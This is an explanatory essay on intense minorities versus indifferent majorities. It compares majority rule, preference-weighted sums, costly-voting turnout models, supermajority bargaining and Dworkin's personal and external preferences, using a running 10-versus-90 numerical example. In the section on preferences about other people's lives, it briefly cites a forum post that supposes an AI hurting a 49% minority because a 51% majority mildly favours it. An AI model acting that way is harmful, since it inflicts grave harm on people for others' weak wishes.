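# Intense Minorities and Indifferent Majorities: Who Prevails Under Majority Rule and Under Proportional Weighting

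## The problem and the terms it needs

In democratic theory, the problem of intensity arises when a group must choose between an option that a few members want badly and one that many more prefer but hardly care about. Majority rule gives the decision to the many, while adding up how much everyone cares may give it to the few. The problem raises a moral question about who ought to win and a factual question about who does win under a given procedure, and the two are easy to confuse.

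The political scientist Robert Dahl set out the problem in *A Preface to Democratic Theory* (1956). Casella and Sanchez summarise his position in *Democracy and Intensity of Preferences*, which tests two voting schemes on Californian ballot measures. In their summary, Dahl holds that an intense minority should be able to beat an indifferent majority, for both ethical and practical reasons, but only if the minority really is intense and the majority really is indifferent.

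The "only if" makes this hard. It is easy to design a rule that helps minorities. If any change requires a two-thirds vote, 34 people out of 100 can block it even if they barely care, but a group of 10 can't block it alone, however much its members care. Dahl wanted a rule that could distinguish genuine cases of an intense minority from the others, and he concluded that none was realistically available. People's feelings are hard to observe, it is hard to decide when a case qualifies, and American constitutional rules serve other purposes.

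According to Wikisum's *Dahl*, unsigned student notes whose host does not vouch for their accuracy, Dahl thought that neither judicial review nor the equal representation of states in the US Senate solved the problem, although both have a reputation for protecting intense minorities. The Senate fails because two seats per state give people in small states extra weight on every issue, including the ones they don't care about, and give no extra weight to an intense minority spread thinly across the country.

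Dahl makes a case for sometimes letting the minority win, which Kendall and Carey (1968) quote in *The “Intensity” Problem and Democratic Theory*, a critical reply to him. Someone who is happy with majority rule when both sides feel about equally strongly might still find it intolerable when a bare majority slightly prefers one option and a bare minority very strongly prefers the other. Dahl wrote of majority rule, "Probably no one would advocate the Rule for every situation". Kendall and Carey complain that he gives no ethical argument for this and appeals instead to the value of stability. They make a similar complaint about Henry Mayo, another democratic theorist of the time. Mayo agreed that it would offend common sense for the lukewarm to overrule the passionate, but he thought the situation artificial and unlikely to arise, except perhaps with alienated or permanent minorities.

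### An example with numbers

The controller is whoever or whatever acts on a group's combined preferences, such as a government, a committee, a politician or a machine. A person's strength of preference, or intensity, is how much they gain from getting the option they prefer rather than the other one.

Strength of preference in this sense is how much more a person values one outcome than another, not how much they care about the subject. A parent who is passionate about schools may see almost no difference between two school bills, and so have a strength of preference between them close to zero.

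Suppose 100 people are choosing between options A and B. Ten want B, with a strength of 20 each, and the other ninety want A, with a strength of 1 each. A controller could proceed in three obvious ways.

Under majority rule, each vote counts once and the option with more votes wins. If everyone votes, A wins 90 to 10. The rule ignores strength of preference by design, so B's supporters would lose by the same margin even if their strength were 20,000. The mathematician Kenneth May proved in 1952 that, among rules for choosing between two options based only on which one each voter prefers, majority rule is the only one that treats all voters alike, treats both options alike and lets a single changed vote break a tie.

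Under weighting by strength, each preference counts in proportion to its strength, and the side with the larger total wins. B's total is 10 × 20 = 200 and A's is 90 × 1 = 90, so B wins. Casella and Sanchez use this total as their standard of efficiency, so the efficient winner is the side whose members together value winning more.

The last option is to divide control by numbers, giving each group a share equal to its share of the population. The ten people who want B get one tenth. That could mean one decision in every ten, or a tenth of the budget. For a single decision that can't be split, it could mean a random ballot, where the controller draws one voter at random and carries out that voter's choice, which gives B a 10% chance.

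People call both of these alternatives to majority rule "proportional", which causes confusion. Weighting by strength gives each person influence in proportion to how strongly they feel, but the result is still winner-take-all, and the ninety people who want A get nothing. Dividing control by numbers gives each group a share in proportion to its size. Nobody is shut out completely, but this method ignores strength of feeling, as a majority vote does. An intense minority that asks for "proportional" treatment could be asking for everything or for a tenth, depending on which method it means.

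### How intense is intense enough?

B's victory in the sum depends on the numbers, so it's worth working out when it holds in general. Suppose that the minority makes up a fraction *m* of a group of *N* people, with average strength *S*, and that the majority has average strength *s*. The minority's total is *mNS* and the majority's is (1 − *m*)*Ns*. The minority wins the sum when

*mNS* > (1 − *m*)*Ns*, or in other words *S*/*s* > (1 − *m*)/*m*.

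The size of the whole group cancels out, so under proportional weighting the minority wins if the ratio of its strength of feeling to the majority's is greater than the ratio of the majority's numbers to its own. For a minority of 10%, the threshold is 0.9/0.1 = 9. The ten people in the example feel 20 times as strongly as the rest, so they win. If they felt only 8 times as strongly, they would lose by 80 to 90.

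| Minority's share of the group | Ratio of strengths it must exceed to win the sum |
|---|---|
| 49% | 1.04 |
| 40% | 1.5 |
| 25% | 3 |
| 10% | 9 |
| 1% | 99 |

The threshold climbs quickly as the minority shrinks. It is very low in Dahl's passage, where a bare majority faces a bare minority. At 49% against 51%, the minority wins when intensities are added up if it cares about 4% more, which is far less than "very strongly preferred" implies.

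Something like this turned up in the Californian data. Casella and Sanchez recruited 647 people online, asked how they would vote on four propositions, and had them divide 100 points among the four by importance. One proposition would have required state law enforcement to check immigration status after an infraction and report undocumented immigrants. In one of the two samples it failed by 129 votes to 125, yet its supporters had assigned it more points in total than its opponents had. Because the sides were so close in size, supporters only had to assign it just over 3% more points on average than opponents did. In the other sample the proposition also failed narrowly, 136 to 130, but there its opponents had assigned it more points in total. When the sides are this close, which one has more points may depend on who happened to take the survey.

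(Points of this kind only measure importance relative to the other propositions on the list. Everyone gets 100, so a person consumed by all four issues looks the same as a person bored by all four. Kendall and Carey doubted that the more common poll question, which asks whether people agree "strongly" or "mildly", measures anything a political system could use. The strengths of 20 and 1 in the example are true by stipulation, which is a luxury no real controller has.)

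The condition depends on each group's average strength, so the people within a group do not have to feel equally strongly. Suppose that one of the ten has a strength of 191 and the other nine have a strength of 1, like each member of the majority. The total is still 200, and B still wins. A minority with the larger total may therefore consist of one desperate person and nine mild sympathisers.

### Three things people call indifference

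The ninety people in the example want A, but not very much. They are therefore not literally indifferent, although the standard phrase for a majority facing an intense minority is "indifferent majority".

Kendall and Carey open with a story that contains the same slide from weak preference to indifference. Two couples have finished dinner and are deciding whether to play bridge, go to the movies, listen to chamber music or sit and chat. Mr. Smith is exhausted and badly wants to sit and chat. The other three each have a preference but "don't much care". A few lines later, when Kendall and Carey set out the view they mean to attack, they describe the choice as "a matter of indifference" to those three, and so it seems obvious that Mr. Smith should get his way. The word "indifference" can refer to at least three different conditions.

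A person with no preference is exactly indifferent and gains nothing from one option over the other. Someone who has never heard of the issue may well be indifferent too. Kendall and Carey cite survey research finding that Americans mostly "do not know or care" about the major issues of public policy.

A person has a weak preference when they favour one option by a small amount. Most of the "indifferent majorities" in the literature have weak preferences, and so do the ninety.

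A person can also be willing to go along with others. This is about what the person will do, while the other two are about what the person would gain. Mrs. Smith may prefer the movies and still cheerfully stay in, or she may prefer them only slightly and refuse to give way.

Under majority rule, the outcome can depend on whether the majority has a weak preference or none at all. Suppose the ninety are exactly indifferent and therefore abstain. B then wins the vote 10 to 0 and the weighted sum 200 to 0. Majority rule and weighting by strength agree, so this case poses no problem of intensity.

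Now give each of the ninety the faintest preference for A, a strength of 0.001, and suppose that they all turn up to vote. The sum barely moves: 200 for B against 0.09 for A. The vote goes from 10–0 for B to 90–10 for A. Keep raising the majority's strength and nothing further happens to the vote, while A's total creeps upward until it overtakes B's at a strength of 200/90, or about 2.2. Beyond that point A wins under both rules. The two rules therefore conflict only while the majority's strength is above zero and below about 2.2. The whole dispute between them is over weak preferences. (It also relies on people with almost nothing at stake bothering to vote, which is a doubtful assumption whenever voting takes any effort.)

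Abstention also matters when the ninety are exactly indifferent. If they each vote by coin toss instead of abstaining, they split about evenly on average, so B's ten determined supporters give it the advantage. B wins outright about 83% of the time and ties about 5% of the time. That leaves roughly a 12% chance that A wins on the votes of people who had no reason to want it, even though the sum would still be 200 to 0 in B's favor.

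### Intense and committed

Willingness to go along also matters on the minority's side. An intense minority gains a lot from getting its way. A committed minority is a smaller group whose members will not change their choice whatever others do. The two groups need not be made up of the same people.

Mr. Smith is intense but not committed. He "cares enormously" about the evening, but will grudgingly play bridge if the others choose it. Kendall and Carey insist on this distinction between what people want and what they do. In a footnote they describe a man with his pay in his hand who wants above all to disappear and start again, but goes home to a miserable household out of duty. They reject the view that he must "prefer" to go home because that is where he went. A person can also be committed without being intense. A delegate under binding instructions may not care at all about the item on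 the agenda and still vote the same way every time.

Once the votes or strengths are recorded, commitment does not affect the result of a majority vote or a sum of strengths. Ten people who each have a strength of 20 add 10 votes to the first and 200 to the second, whether they would accept defeat or fight on for years. Commitment matters when the result depends on who gives way. If a jury must be unanimous, a juror who refuses to change his vote can prevent a verdict, whether he feels strongly about the case or is merely stubborn.

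This somewhat weakens Dahl's claim that the minority should prevail on both ethical and practical grounds. The ethical ground concerns how much people lose, which depends on the strength of their preferences. The practical ground, stability, concerns what they do after losing, and a group of Mr. Smiths poses no great threat to anyone. According to the Wikisum notes, Dahl thought democracy was incompatible with a different distribution, in which two equal groups hold strong and opposing beliefs, as in the American Civil War. If both sides feel equally strongly, the ratio of strengths is 1 and the sum is a tie, so adding up preferences gives a controller no guidance. Peace then depends on whether the losing side accepts the result.

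## Majority rule with full turnout and with costly voting

May's theorem, the best-known formal argument for majority rule, leaves strength of preference out from the start. In May's framework, a voting rule takes one piece of information from each person (whether they prefer A, prefer B or are indifferent) and returns A, B or a tie. May asked which rules meet four conditions:

- The rule gives a result for every possible combination of preferences.
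- Swapping two people's votes never changes the result (anonymity).
- If everyone switches sides, the result switches too (neutrality).
- If A is tied or winning and one person moves towards A while nobody else moves, A wins outright (positive responsiveness).

Only majority rule meets all four conditions. Anonymity means that only the numbers on each side matter. If the numbers are equal and everyone switches sides, the numbers stay the same, so the result must too. But neutrality requires the result to reverse, so it must be a tie. If one of B's supporters then becomes indifferent, positive responsiveness turns the tie into a win for A, and further moves towards A keep it a win. So A wins whenever it has more supporters and, by neutrality, the same holds for B.

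A rule that weights votes by strength breaks anonymity in May's sense. Suppose three of the ten B supporters trade votes with three of the ninety A supporters, and each person keeps their own strength. B's supporters are now seven people with a strength of 20 and three with a strength of 1, for a total of 143. A's are 87 people with a strength of 1 and three with a strength of 20, for a total of 147. The weighted winner has changed from B to A, although the count is still 90 to 10. Someone who favours weighting could fairly reply that their rule also treats people alike, since a unit of strength counts the same whoever has it. May's conditions rule out that reply because they don't take strength into account.

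### The odds of being on the winning side

The political scientist Douglas Rae offered a more practical defence in 1969. He imagined someone choosing a voting rule for a committee before knowing what proposals will come up. This person wants to minimise how often they support a proposal that fails or oppose one that passes. Rae argued that majority rule is the best choice, and Michael Taylor published a general proof the same year. The result assumes that members decide independently and that each is equally likely to support or oppose a proposal.

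In a group of three, a member gets their way under majority rule unless both of the others disagree, so they win 75% of the time. If a proposal needs unanimous support, a member who opposes it always wins, but a member who supports it wins only when both of the others do too, which happens 25% of the time. On average, a member wins 62.5% of the time under unanimity. In general, majority rule satisfies the larger group on every proposal, so a person who doesn't know which group they will be in is most likely to get their way under it.

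Someone equally likely to be any of the 100 people in the running example has a 90% chance of getting their way if A wins and a 10% chance if B does, so Rae's criterion favours A. But their expected gain is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 from A and 0.1 × 20 = 2 from B. The argument treats every defeat as equally bad, while the problem of intensity arises because some defeats are worse than others. The independence assumption is also doubtful when the same ten people are in the minority on issue after issue.

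### When the larger side also has the larger total

Majority rule maximises total welfare if both sides care equally on average, because the ratio of strengths is then 1, which is below the last section's threshold of (1 − *m*)/*m* for any group smaller than half.

Whether the two averages match depends on how people's preferences arise. Pivato (2014) shows that if certain plausible random processes generate these preferences, the majority's choice in a large population will very probably also have the highest total welfare. Drexl and Kleiner likewise find that majority voting gives the highest total welfare within a class of plausible rules. In the running example, however, strength of preference is correlated with the side a person is on, and a larger population doesn't remove that correlation.

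Manski (2024), in *Using Ordinal Voting to Compare the Utilitarian Welfare of a Status Quo*, is more cautious than Pivato, whom he quotes as calling agreement between the two rules "a mild assumption". In his setup, A is the status quo and B is a proposed replacement. The controller knows how well off people are under A and how they voted, but not how well off they would be under B. Manski proves that the controller can never determine from this information which policy has the higher total welfare.

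The running example fits on his scale, where each person's welfare lies between 0 and 1. Suppose A is worth 0 and B is worth 1 to each of the ten, while A is worth 0.5 and B is worth 0.45 to each of the ninety. Average welfare is 0.45 under A and 0.505 under B, so B is better. The controller sees only the average of 0.45 under A and the 10% vote for B, and can tell only that average welfare under B is between 0 and 0.55.

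A cautious controller can choose the policy whose largest possible mistake is smaller, which decision theorists call minimising the maximum regret. Wrongly keeping A could lower average welfare by up to 0.10, and wrongly switching to B could lower it by up to 0.45, so this controller keeps A. Manski shows that such a controller adopts the new policy when its share of the vote exceeds average welfare under the old one. If A were worth only 0.1 to each of the ninety, average welfare under A would be 0.09, and a 10% vote would be enough to replace it. Under majority rule, the threshold is 50% however low welfare is under the status quo.

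All of this assumes that everyone votes. Manski quotes the constitutional scholar John Hart Ely, who suggested in 1977 that democracy does reflect the intensity of preferences, because people with little at stake are less likely to campaign or vote.

### Voting when it costs something

Krishna and Morgan (2012), in *Majority Rule and Utilitarian Welfare*, built a model in which Ely's guess comes out exactly right. Each person supports A or B with some strength, and also faces a personal cost of voting, such as a long journey or lost wages. People care only about the outcome. They therefore vote when

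cost < strength × chance that their vote is pivotal.

A pivotal vote makes or breaks a tie, and a coin toss settles ties. Suppose that costs are uniform, meaning that a person's cost is equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and some maximum. The share of people who vote is then proportional to their strength times their pivotal chance. Adding up over each side gives

(votes for B)/(votes for A) = (total strength for B)/(total strength for A) × (pivotal chance for B)/(pivotal chance for A).

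The first ratio on the right compares the two sides' total strength, as weighting by strength does. The second, the pivotal ratio, can't reverse the result, because an extra vote is more likely to matter for the side that is behind, which is more often exactly one vote short. Suppose B has the larger total strength but A expects more votes. The left side is then below 1. On the right, the strength ratio is above 1 because B has the larger total, and the pivotal ratio is above 1 because B is behind. This is a contradiction, so the side with the larger total strength must expect more votes.

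The side that expects more votes can still lose, but Krishna and Morgan's main theorem shows that, as the electorate grows, the side with the larger total strength wins with a probability that approaches 1. The chance of being pivotal shrinks towards zero, so only people with very low costs still vote. Turnout falls towards zero as a percentage, but the number of voters keeps rising. The result doesn't require uniformly distributed costs, because only costs near zero matter in a large electorate, and almost any smooth distribution is approximately uniform over a short enough interval.

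In the running example, suppose the size of the group varies randomly around 100, each member has a 10% chance of being one of B's intense supporters, and voting costs are uniform between 0 and 20. In equilibrium, about 18% of B's supporters and about 1.2% of A's vote. B gets 1.8 votes on average and A gets 1.05, and B wins about two-thirds of the time.

With a million people in the same proportions, B gets roughly 70 votes and A roughly 40, and B wins more than 99% of the time. B's supporters care 20 times as much as A's but turn out at only about 15 times the rate, because being ahead makes each of their votes less likely to change the result.

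Krishna and Morgan consider a similar extreme case, in which 90% of people favour one candidate and the other 10% feel at least 9 times as strongly. That is the threshold for a 10% minority in the last section's table. They conclude that the minority will turn out at at least 9 times the majority's rate and elect its candidate.

A minority usually needs intensity to win, because being outnumbered does not raise its turnout enough. *Large Electorates and Decisive Minorities* (Campbell 1999) studies whether "zealous" minorities can win a majority vote when voting is costly. According to *Group Decision-Making in the Shadow of Disagreement* (Eliaz, Ray and Razin 2003), Campbell found that a minority no more zealous than the majority fights harder in a large electorate but still usually loses. Krishna and Morgan's equations lead to the same conclusion. If the ten and the ninety all had a strength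 of 1, the minority would turn out at about twice the majority's rate in a very large electorate, but would still lose by more than four votes to one.

### Compulsory voting and two-thirds rules

Compulsory voting undoes this result. Someone already at the polling station loses nothing more by marking the ballot, so even a preference of strength 0.001 is reason enough to do it. In Krishna and Morgan's model, A therefore wins 90–10 again. In a separate paper, Krishna and Morgan note that over 40 countries had compulsory voting laws, including Australia and Belgium. In this model, the representative electorate that people usually cite in defence of these laws is the problem, because it gives voters with weak preferences their full weight.

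Raising the threshold for victory also breaks the link between votes and total strength. If B needs two-thirds of the votes to replace A, it must get twice as many votes as A. Krishna and Morgan show that this requires four times A's total strength.

The extra factor of two comes from turnout. Near a two-thirds threshold, two votes in favour offset one vote against. A single vote against can therefore flip the result from a clear win to a clear loss, while a vote in favour can at most make or break a tie. Votes against are about twice as likely to be pivotal, so opponents have more reason to vote. If a proposal needs *a* votes in favour for every *b* against, its supporters need more than (*a*/*b*)² times the opponents' total strength.

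| Share of votes B needs | Total strength B must exceed | Result in a large electorate (B has 200) |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 90 | B wins |
| 3/5 | 202.5 | A wins |
| 2/3 | 360 | A wins |

So a 60% threshold is already enough to defeat the ten. If the roles are reversed, so that A is the proposal and needs two-thirds, A falls far short, because it would need a total above 800 and has 90. With compulsory voting, A would get 90% of the vote and easily clear the same threshold.

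Faravelli and Man (2020), in *Generalized majority rules*, find that a range of other thresholds does as well as simple majority in the limit when everyone knows in advance how support divides. They also find that, as the population grows, every voting rule eventually does worse than declaring the expected majority the winner without an election. That shortcut is fine if the side with more supporters also has the greater total strength of preference. In the running example, it would pick A.

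### Do the assumptions hold?

Krishna and Morgan (2015), in the published *Majority Rule and Utilitarian Welfare*, allow the size of the electorate to vary much more than earlier models did. They identify conditions on the distributions of strengths, costs and electorate sizes under which the side with the larger total still wins for certain in the limit. They also show that the other side can win without those conditions.

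The 2012 draft assumes that a person's cost of voting is unrelated to which side they are on and how strongly they feel. Without this assumption, the side with the larger total can lose. Suppose that B's supporters work longer hours or live further from the polls, so that their costs run from zero to three times the maximum for A's. For any given chance of being pivotal, a third as many of them vote as would if they had A's costs. B's total in the equation then falls to 200/3, or about 67, and A wins with 90. In this example, A wins whenever B's supporters face costs more than about 2.2 times as high. A poor minority with a lot at stake could easily be in that position.

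A bigger problem is that a single vote is very unlikely to be pivotal. *On the Representativeness of Voter Turnout* (Kaplow and Kominers, 2020) collects estimates from actual elections. In the 2008 US presidential election, the chance that one vote would decide the result was about 1 in 60 million on average. It was about 1 in 89,000 in US House elections and 1 in 15,000 in state legislative elections.

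If victory is worth $20,000 to each of B's supporters and $1,000 to each of A's, then voting in the presidential election is worth about a thirtieth of a cent to a B supporter and less than a five-hundredth of a cent to an A supporter. Even in a state legislative race, it is worth only $1.33 and 7 cents, respectively. If people voted only to change the outcome, almost nobody would vote. This matches the model, in which about 110 people out of a million vote, but turnout in real elections is far higher.

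Pivotal-voter models can explain turnout in large electorates under certain assumptions. Myatt argues that a theory of self-interested turnout works well once voters are unsure how popular the candidates are, because the chance of a tie then shrinks more slowly, roughly in proportion to one over the number of voters. The model in *Altruism and Voting* adds concern for other people, which multiplies the perceived benefit of voting by the size of the electorate. If the chance of deciding an election falls as one over *N* while the benefit grows as *N*, these effects cancel, and voting can be worthwhile in an electorate of any size. *Why You Should Vote to Change the Outcome* defends voting on similar grounds, provided that the average social benefit is at least twice the personal cost and the chance of being decisive isn't too small.

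An altruist, though, votes according to what they believe is at stake for everyone, and the strength of their own preference is a tiny part of that. An altruist among the ninety would vote for B if they knew how strongly the ten felt, but if they didn't know, they might turn out to vote for A.

### Voting out of duty

The more common explanation for turnout is that people benefit directly from the act of voting, such as through the satisfaction of doing their duty or expressing a view. Kaplow and Kominers assume that people vote whenever this direct benefit exceeds the cost of voting, and they set the chance of being pivotal to zero.

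Even a small share of people voting out of duty outweighs the strategic voters. Suppose that 1% of the million people vote out of duty, whichever side they favor. They cast 10,000 votes, about 9,000 of them for A. The 110 strategic voters can't close a gap of 8,000, so they no longer have a reason to vote.

The result then depends on who feels the duty. If duty and cost are unrelated to people's preferences, the voters are a fair sample of the population, so A wins, as with full turnout, no matter how few people vote. If duty and cost can vary with preferences in any way, Kaplow and Kominers prove that the voters can have any mix of preferences. They also show that as random variation in duty and cost grows, turnout on every side approaches 50% and the voters come to mirror the population again. We can therefore infer little from the level of turnout alone about whose preferences it reflects.

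Kaplow and Kominers accept that majority rule would regain some weighting by intensity if people with stronger preferences also felt a stronger duty to vote. But they add that people may enjoy voting more when a candidate's position is close to their own, in which case those with extreme (and perhaps intense) views will tend to stay home when both candidates are moderates. Majority rule could then end up further from the larger total than it would with full turnout.

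Because each person has only one vote, there is also a limit to how much turnout can help a minority, whatever its motive. Even if every member of the minority votes, it loses unless the majority's turnout is below *m*/(1 − *m*).

| Minority's share of the group | Majority turnout below which the minority can win |
|---|---|
| 49% | 96% |
| 40% | 67% |
| 25% | 33% |
| 10% | 11% |
| 1% | 1% |

This restriction is severe at ordinary levels of turnout. If half of A's supporters vote, A gets 45 votes and B can get at most 10. A minority of 40% can plausibly win through higher turnout, but a minority of 10% usually has to rely on something else, such as a politician's fear of losing its votes.

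### Evidence on who turns out

The model assumes that people respond to their strength of preference multiplied by their chance of being pivotal. The evidence that they respond to their chance of being pivotal is weak. Kaplow and Kominers report that in 2008 a voter's chance of deciding the presidential election was more than a hundred times higher in some states than in others, but turnout differed far less. Close races do seem to draw a few more voters, but they also get more publicity and campaigning. Kaplow and Kominers also cite field experiments from 2017 in which people's beliefs about how close a race was had essentially no effect on whether they voted.

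They also cite several studies finding that people are more likely to vote if others will find out whether they did. Research on postal voting fits with this. Postal voting makes voting easier but also removes the chance to be seen at the polls, and these changes have opposite effects on turnout. Strength of feeling may still matter, but the evidence suggests that if strong feelings bring people to the polls, they do so mainly through duty or self-expression, in which case turnout need not rise in proportion to strength.

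The best field evidence for a more calculating voter comes from local referendums on alcohol sales in Texas. *A Group Rule–Utilitarian Approach to Voter Turnout* applies a model in which people follow the turnout rule that would be best for their side if everyone on it did the same. In such a model, a side with more at stake per person should accept higher voting costs. The predictions broadly matched the data, and the model did better than a simple one in which people vote only to express themselves. This gives Ely's conjecture some support, but the evidence is indirect because it doesn't come from measuring how strongly people feel and observing who votes.

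*Cumulative Voting Increases Minority Turnout and Representation* (Casella, Guo and Jiang, 2021) compares election systems in a laboratory experiment where participants faced a cost of voting. Under cumulative voting, each voter has as many votes as there are seats and can give them all to one candidate. As theory predicts, this system raised minority turnout relative to the majority's and increased the minority's share of seats. The experiment supports the idea that people vote more when voting can achieve more. However, it changed what a minority's votes could win rather than how much its members cared.

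### Groups that must agree or get nothing

Some groups need broad agreement and get nothing without it. Eliaz, Ray and Razin (2007), in *Group decision-making in the shadow of disagreement*, give the example of an academic department that will lose a post to the dean if it can't agree on a candidate. Here the risk of deadlock, rather than the effort of voting, discourages people from pressing their preferences.

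In their model, each member insists on A, insists on B or declares neutrality. An option passes if its supporters and the neutral members together reach a required supermajority. If only one option passes, the group adopts it, and if both pass, a coin toss decides. If neither passes, the result is disagreement, the outcome everyone likes least.

Insisting on an option matters only if it blocks the other one. Suppose a member values her favourite at 12, the other option at 6 and disagreement at 0. If her favourite can still pass, blocking the other option gives her 12 for certain instead of a coin toss worth 9, a gain of 3. If the other side has already blocked her favourite, insisting gives her 0 instead of 6. She should insist only if the first situation is at least twice as likely as the second. A colleague with the same values, except that she values the other option at 1, stands to gain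 5.5 and lose 1, so she will insist at much worse odds. Strength of preference therefore affects behaviour here even without costly voting.

Each person's best choice also depends on what they expect others to do, so the same group can settle into different equilibria. Eliaz and colleagues prove that there is always an equilibrium in which the majority is more willing to insist than the minority, which gives it the advantage in both numbers and aggression. In other equilibria, the minority is more willing to insist. Members of the majority expect this, and all but those most committed to their option go neutral to avoid deadlock. In every equilibrium of this kind, the minority gets its way more often than the majority does, which Eliaz and colleagues call a "tyranny of the minority".

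These equilibria exist only if the required supermajority falls short of unanimity, the minority's expected share is larger than the share needed to block an option, and the group is large enough. A fairly small group can be enough. In one computed example, each member has a 40% chance of being on the minority side, and an option needs three-quarters support. The majority always has the advantage with 4 members, but with 12 there is also an equilibrium that favours the minority.

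If the minority's expected share is too small to block, no minority equilibrium exists in large groups. A stricter requirement does not reliably help a minority, because it makes blocking easier but winning harder. Under unanimity, some distributions of preferences produce no minority equilibria at any group size.

The minority can prevail without caring more than the majority. Eliaz and colleagues give both sides the same distribution of preference strengths, so when the minority wins, it is because everyone expects it to hold out. A controller who watched such a group would see a determined minority beat a compliant majority, and might well wrongly conclude that the minority felt more strongly.

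Under the same rules, the outcome depends heavily on whether the ten can block A. If an option needs 67 votes out of 100, they can't. Even if all ninety go neutral, both options pass, and the best the ten can get is a coin toss. If an option needs 91, the ten can block A, and B wins if no more than nine of the ninety insist on A. If ten or more insist, neither option passes and the group gets nothing.

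## Adding up strengths of preference

Turnout and the threat of deadlock don't reliably reflect how much people care, so a controller who wants strength of preference to decide the outcome might try to measure how strongly each person feels and add up the results.

In *Voting Squared*, Posner and Weyl (2015) argue for giving weight to strength of preference. They say that equal votes give everyone an equal chance to influence the outcome but don't give proportional weight to people with stronger interests in it, and that this leads to the tyranny of the majority. They also argue that remedies such as supermajority rules, cumulative voting and rights enforced by judges all work badly, causing problems such as gridlock or corruption.

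The argument for weighting by strength needs three premises:

1. A person with a stronger preference has more at stake.
2. It is possible to compare one person's stakes with another's.
3. The side with more at stake in total should prevail.

In the running example, the premises lead to B, by 200 to 90. Critics have attacked all three.

### Strong wants and strong beliefs

If strength of preference means how much a person gains, stronger preferences mean higher stakes by definition. But a controller can't observe gains directly. It sees people marching, donating money or saying they care enormously, and people may do these things without having much to gain.

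Peter Jones raises one version of this problem in *Intense Preferences, Strong Beliefs and Democratic Decision-Making* (1988). Some decisions call for a judgement rather than a preference, and some people who seem to want different things really disagree about whether a policy will work or is right. Jones accepts that intensity should ideally influence decisions about wants but questions its relevance to judgements.

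Suppose a village must choose between building a phone mast (A) and doing without one (B). Ninety residents would like slightly better reception, a preference of strength 1 each. The other ten believe the mast will make them seriously ill, and each reports a strength of 20. If they are right, 200 is a fair measure of what they stand to lose. If they are wrong, they will lose only some peace of mind, worth perhaps 3 each, and the true totals are 90 for A and 30 for B. The ten feel equally strongly in both cases, so the strength of their feelings doesn't help us tell which case is true.

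For a question of fact, the weight of a vote should depend on how likely the voter is to be right. If people judge independently, both answers are equally likely beforehand and both mistakes are equally bad, the best rule gives each vote a weight of log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is that voter's chance of being right. Someone who is right 90% of the time then gets more weight than five people combined who are each right 60% of the time, and someone who is right half the time gets no weight, however sure they feel.

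Jones considers how far this counts against pressure groups, vote trading and schemes that let people spread points across issues, since none of them separates intense wants from strong beliefs. Majority rule doesn't separate them either, and the ninety may be just as wrong about their reception. But under majority rule each mistaken person has only one vote, while adding up strengths of preference gives the most influence to whoever is most convinced.

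### Preferences about other people's lives

In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), as summarised in BLTC Research's *Preference*, Ronald Dworkin distinguished personal preferences, which are about what the person holding them does or gets, from external preferences, which are about what other people do or get. He argued that treating people as equals means respecting their personal preferences and ignoring their external ones, because counting both is double counting.

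In his example, a community is choosing between a swimming pool and a theatre, and some people who never swim support the pool because they admire athletes. Each swimmer then benefits from someone else's preference as well as their own, while a theatregoer without such admirers benefits only from their own.

Leaving out external preferences can change the winner. Suppose B is a ban on Sunday trading, and each supporter's strength of 20 consists of 5 for their own quiet Sundays and 15 for stopping other people from shopping. Only the 5 is personal, so B's total falls from 200 to 50 and A wins with 90. B would win only if the personal part were more than 9.

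Dworkin's rule can also protect a minority. *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, a forum post about what goals to give a powerful AI, describes an AI that always picks the option that would beat every other in a one-on-one vote. If 51% of people think it would be "sort of nice" to hurt the other 49% as much as possible, this AI will do it. Adding up strengths of preference would prevent this if the victims cared more than about 1.04 times as much as the majority, which they surely would. But if the majority were passionate sadists, the sum could favor hurting the minority, while Dworkin's rule would still give the majority's wish to hurt people no weight.

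The problem with the rule is that compassion is also an external preference. Applied strictly, the rule excludes a parent's hopes for a child and a healthy person's support for wheelchair ramps. But counting such preferences creates a different problem. Someone who would gain 5 from A but supports B for other people's sake is counted on B's side, and the sum omits what they would give up.

Dworkin thought no real political process could separate the two kinds of preference, so he did not propose a corrected sum. He defended individual rights as protection in cases where external preferences would probably decide the outcome.

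### Finding a common scale

Economists can measure a person's preferences through choices between gambles. If Alice is indifferent between tea and a coin toss between coffee and water, then tea lies halfway between water and coffee on her scale. But doubling every number on that scale would describe her choices equally well. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020) explain in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* that such numbers therefore give no meaning to the claim that the gap between coffee and tea is twice as big for her as the gap between beer and vodka is for someone else.

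In the running example, the strengths of B's supporters would fit their choices just as well if they were all divided by 20, but B would then lose by 10 to 90 instead of winning by 200 to 90.

In everyday life, though, people seem to compare strengths of preference all the time. *Interpersonal comparisons of the good* (Coakley, 2015) treats the obstacle as a lack of knowledge rather than an impossibility, and rough knowledge may be enough. The controller estimates that B's supporters care 20 times as much as A's. B needs a ratio of only 9, so it is still the right choice if the true ratio is half the estimate. But if the split were 49% against 51%, an error of a few per cent could reverse the result.

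Money is the most familiar common measure, but it is a poor one when some people are much richer than others. Suppose each of the ten would pay $2,000 for B and each of the ninety would pay $100 for A, so the ratio is still 20. If the ten are rich and a dollar matters three times as much to each of the ninety, each of the ten gains only about 6.7 times as much as each of the ninety, and A has the larger total gain. Whenever a dollar matters more than about 2.2 times as much to the ninety, A is the better option and wins a majority vote, but B wins if we add up what people would pay.

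### Giving everyone the same range

Normalisation replaces the missing comparison with a convention. The simplest version gives everyone the same range, with their worst option at 0 and their best at 1. If the controller faces a single yes/no decision, everyone gains 1 from getting their way, so adding up the gains is the same as counting heads, and A wins 90 to 10.

Other statistical conventions have the same result. With only two options, any ordinary measure of how spread out a person's values are depends only on the gap between them, so equalizing people's spreads also equalizes their gaps.

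A person's strength of preference on one issue therefore counts only relative to their strength on other issues. Suppose the controller makes everyone's range equal across a programme of separate yes/no decisions. A person's range is the sum of their strengths on all the decisions, so their weight on one decision is their strength on it divided by that sum.

If each of the ten has a strength of 20 on this decision and 5 on all the others combined, each has a weight here of 20/25, or 0.8. If each of the ninety has a strength of 1 here and 19 elsewhere, each has a weight of 0.05, and B wins by 8 to 4.5. But if each of the ten has strengths elsewhere that add up to 380, their individual weight here falls to 20/400, or 0.05, and A wins by 4.5 to 0.5. As with the 100 points in the Californian survey, a person who has a lot at stake on every issue gets no extra influence.

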